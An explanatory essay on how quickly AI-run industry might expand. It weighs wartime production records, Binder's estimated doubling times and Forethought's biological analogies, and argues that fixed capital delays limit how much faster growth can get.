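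There are good reasons to expect AI to eventually expand production faster than humans have. Wartime factories had poor drawings and half-trained workers, and their managers learned on the job. Current production methods also suit human workers, who need offices, driver's cabs and labour-saving machines. Binder has since estimated that dropping such features, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner and reviving older methods that use less equipment would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The longer end of that range seems more likely, because Binder is unsure how far engineers could simplify real equipment.

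Forethought goes further. It expects robots to become cheaper with experience, as aircraft and ships did, so that growth speeds up. The growth rate would double after one to five doublings in the number of robots. In the long run, Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite floating plants that double in under 48 hours. These examples are evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but a fly grows on food that other organisms have already made, and it doesn't have to refine metal or build a chip plant. They are weak evidence for how fast industry could grow while robots still use today's kinds of lathes and power stations.

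Speeding up production also brings diminishing returns if delays stay the same. Suppose AI doubled the growth rate that Binder's economy could reach without delays, from 0.70 to 1.40, while new capital still took a year to start producing. The doubling time would fall from 19 months to 12, and doubling the rate again would cut it only to about 8 months. For the economy to grow much faster, AI would also have to shorten the delay.

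Wartime speed is a reasonable minimum to expect of automated industry in steps that depend on knowledge, such as correcting drawings, training operators and copying a proven plant. For total output, the growth rates of the fastest-growing wartime products are closer to an upper limit, at least for the first few years. Wartime producers could hire idle workers, take over large civilian industries and sell everything they made to the government. An AI that thought much faster than people would start without most of those advantages.

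In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these estimates. Someone who reposted the interview on an online forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That is a fair criticism, because the model assumes full automation from the start. More direct evidence could come before full automation if AI-managed firms began to copy whole factories. Makers of machine tools and power equipment would be the most informative cases, because the economy can't keep doubling faster than their output does.
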